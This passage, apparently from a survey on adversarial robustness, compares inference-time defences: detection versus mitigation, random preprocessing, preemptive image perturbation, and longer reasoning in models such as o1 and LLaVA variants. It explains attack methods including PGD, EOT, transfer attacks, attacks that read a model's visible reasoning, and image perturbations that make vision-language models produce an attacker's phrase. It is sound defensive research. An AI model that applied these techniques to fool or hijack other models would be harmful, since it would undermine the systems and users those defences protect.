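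In this setting, an honest trainer produces a model f, the attacker studies f and submits an input, and the defender responds. The defender may have private information from the trainer. All three can draw labelled examples of the task, but the attacker and defender draw far fewer than the trainer. A defence by detection works if the defender flags every input that f gets wrong. A defence by mitigation may also replace f's answer with a correct one. Both must leave nearly all ordinary inputs unflagged.

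For classification, a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A detector counts as mitigation because the defender can return f's answer whenever the detector raises no flag. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender flags every input on which the mitigation's answer differs from f's. Each input has only one correct label, so the two answers must differ whenever f is wrong and the mitigation is right. This comparison takes little extra computation, unlike Tramèr's search.

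A defensive perturbation that reliably corrected attacked pictures would therefore also reveal them, because a developer could classify each picture with and without the perturbation and flag any disagreement. Zhang and Xu's targeted variant would be a poor detector. It lowered the Mixup network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 32 points, so the comparison would flag at least that share of clean pictures.

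The equivalence doesn't hold for generative tasks, where an input can have many correct outputs, so two models may disagree when both are right. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed such a task, in which mitigation is possible but detection isn't.

The questions in this task have levels of difficulty. A correct answer to a question at level k is itself a question, at level k + √k or higher. An attacker can keep giving f its own answers as new questions until f fails. Encryption hides the level, so a detector can't identify the last question as unusually hard. But if the trainer used K examples, a defender with roughly √K fresh examples can answer that question.

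The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data, short proofs that anyone can check but that reveal only that a claim is true, and unforgeable digital signatures. The task is also artificial. The proof shows that work done at inference can sometimes provide robustness that flagging cannot, but the first result applies to an image classifier with one correct label per picture.

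A later version of the paper measures computation instead of examples. It describes a generative task in which no fixed model of limited size is safe, but a defender is safe if it does extra computation after seeing the input. That computation doesn't use the trained model, so the result is only loosely related to defences that wrap around a network.

### Why training for randomness weakens it

A random defence also seems to gain robustness because the attacker can't know its random draw in advance. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that this protection tends to disappear when developers make the defence accurate enough to use.

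Random cropping or noise lowers clean accuracy, so developers usually fine-tune the network on transformed pictures. The network learns to give the same label whichever transformation comes up. If it learned this perfectly, then for every random transformation t,

f(t(x)) = f(x)

The defended network would behave exactly like the undefended one, and attacks on the undefended one would work just as well.

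Gao and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution around +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier checks whether the number is positive. The defence adds a random amount that averages +1, which moves the first class further from the classifier's boundary, to around +2, but the second class onto it, to around 0. Training moves the boundary to match, and a majority vote then averages out the remaining randomness.

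The next table uses Gao and colleagues' formulas with an attack budget of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the defence's noise. The third column shows robustness as they measure it, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The last column shows robust accuracy as defined earlier, which is measured over all inputs.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
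|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier trained on shifted inputs | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote added | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The random shift helps at first by their measure, but the benefit then disappears. It never helps by the usual measure, because the defence causes more mistakes than it prevents.

They found a similar pattern on Imagenette with up to six of BaRT's random transformations. Fine-tuning raised the defended network's clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate at 8/255 to nearly 100%.

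Many older defences were not random enough to require attacks designed for randomness. Athalye and colleagues attacked random resizing and padding with EOT, using 30 draws at each of 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradients. Gao and colleagues broke the same defence completely with one draw at each of 200 steps, or 200 gradients. Each step used a new draw, so the attack still averaged over the randomness across steps.

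The one-number example can't show that random defences are useless, because its undefended classifier is already the best possible, while an ordinary image classifier is far from that. The purifiers that kept some robustness under adaptive attack are evidence that a random defence can add robustness, though it may have come from the denoiser rather than the randomness.

Randomized smoothing gets its robustness from the classifier's tolerance of noise, and keeping the individual draws secret matters little. It is therefore not a counterexample, though it might also look like one.

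*Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a blog post by the same researchers, adds that randomness does hinder attackers who can make only a few queries. They suggest choosing at random among independent sources of evidence, such as different kinds of sensor data, so that an attacker would have to fool all of them at once.

### Perturbing the picture before the attack

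A defender who gets the picture first has a different problem. Let δ be the attacker's change. A defence that acts after the attack needs

f(x + δ + d(x + δ)) = y for every δ within the budget

while a defence that acts before it needs

f(x + d(x) + δ) = y for every δ within the budget

In the second case, the defender starts from the clean picture, which even an ordinary network usually labels correctly, so finding the right label is easy. But the attacker moves last, so f has to give that label to every picture the attacker can reach from x + d(x). The robustness therefore has to come from f, whereas a defence that acts after the attack could in principle use an f that has none.

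Moon, An and Song (2021), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, studied defensive perturbations for people who upload photographs that an attacker might intercept. Before the upload, their method repeatedly attacks the picture with PGD and then adjusts it so that those attacks fail. It doesn't need the correct label, because it uses the network's prediction for the clean picture.

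The defender could change each picture by as much as the attacker could. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks they tried, including one designed against the method:

| Test | Network | Original picture | Prepared picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarially trained | 51.68% | 81.70% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarially trained | 27.52% | 47.14% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Trained on noise, smoothed | 53.01% | 80.71% |
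| ImageNet, ℓ2 budget 3.0 | Trained on noise, smoothed | 8.61% | 57.24% |

The smoothed networks had no adversarial training, so a defence that acts before the attacker can produce large gains without it. These networks already had some robustness, though, from training on noise and from voting.

The attack designed against the method is less informative than it sounds. Moon and colleagues required the attacked picture to stay within a set limit of the original, which the defender had deleted, so the attacker had to reconstruct the original by running the method backwards. At 8/255, this attack left accuracy no lower than on clean pictures. But they counted any picture outside the limit as a failed attack, even if the network misclassified it. A real attacker might not care about the exact limit, so the 81.70% from attacking the prepared picture directly is a better guide.

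Frosio and Kautz (2023), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, tested whether the classifier f must already be robust. They trained a second network to modify each picture so that f's label would be provably safe from attack. On MNIST with an attack budget of 0.3, AutoAttack fooled an ordinary classifier on every picture, even when the defender could change each pixel value by up to 0.4. With a classifier trained for provable robustness at the same attack budget, the defence reduced the share of pictures without a guaranteed correct label from 9.98% to 1.83%.

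An ordinary network may have no nearby region where it correctly labels every picture within the attacker's reach, so the defender has nowhere safe to move the picture. At a smaller budget of 0.1, preparation helped the ordinary classifier a little, but AutoAttack still fooled it on at least 75.69% of pictures.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding defensive changes of the same size to the pictures raised the certified accuracy of a robustly trained classifier from 32.9% to 38.1%. Training the two networks together and allowing defensive changes of up to 32/255 raised it to 57.2%. On MNIST, Frosio and Kautz also tried training the two networks together starting from an ordinary classifier, but the resulting classifier misclassified 88.66% of pictures even without an attack.

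These methods suit a phone that prepares its own photographs before sending them, or someone designing road signs. They don't help when the attacker supplies the picture, which is the case Zhang and Xu were trying to solve.

### Longer reasoning instead of robust training

Large models can also use extra computation at inference by reasoning for longer before they answer, which requires no perturbation and no knowledge of the attack. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini and found that longer reasoning made many kinds of attack less successful. In many cases the success rate approached zero, although there were important exceptions. The researchers had done no adversarial training for the tasks they tested.

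Images were one of the weaker cases. The test used transfer attacks, with pictures that researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that these pictures fooled o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, 46% of the time. The largest amount of reasoning tested reduced this only to 39%.

Longer reasoning can even reduce robustness. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that smaller open models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer, but that the effect reversed if an attacker could see the intermediate reasoning.

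*Get RICH or Die Scaling* offers an explanation for the poor results on images. A model can use extra computation well only if it understands the attacked image well enough to follow the instructions it was given, and adversarial training makes that understanding more likely.

One experiment compared three vision-language models based on LLaVA with different amounts of adversarial training. Each had to describe a picture without being influenced by text in it, while PGD changed the picture by up to 16/255 to make the model produce a phrase chosen by the attacker. The researchers then added an explicit instruction to ignore the text. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps, where a higher value means that the model was further from producing the phrase:

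| Model | Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Image encoder fine-tuned | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive, from pretraining on | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction clearly helped only the most robust model. Each figure is an average of just two runs, though, and the experiment measured the effect of an instruction, not of longer reasoning.

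In a second comparison, which is closer to the question, the researchers adversarially fine-tuned only the image encoder of InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model whose language part has 20 billion parameters. Longer reasoning then improved accuracy on the pictures made to fool Bard much more than it had before the fine-tuning. Given an attacked picture of a weevil, the fine-tuned model mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning and identified it correctly. The original model mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

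Both versions had the same design and reasoning budget, so the difference most likely came from the encoder. If an attack has already removed the snout from the encoder's output, the language model has little to reason about. But the pictures were again transfer attacks, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain would remain under an attack on InternVL itself.
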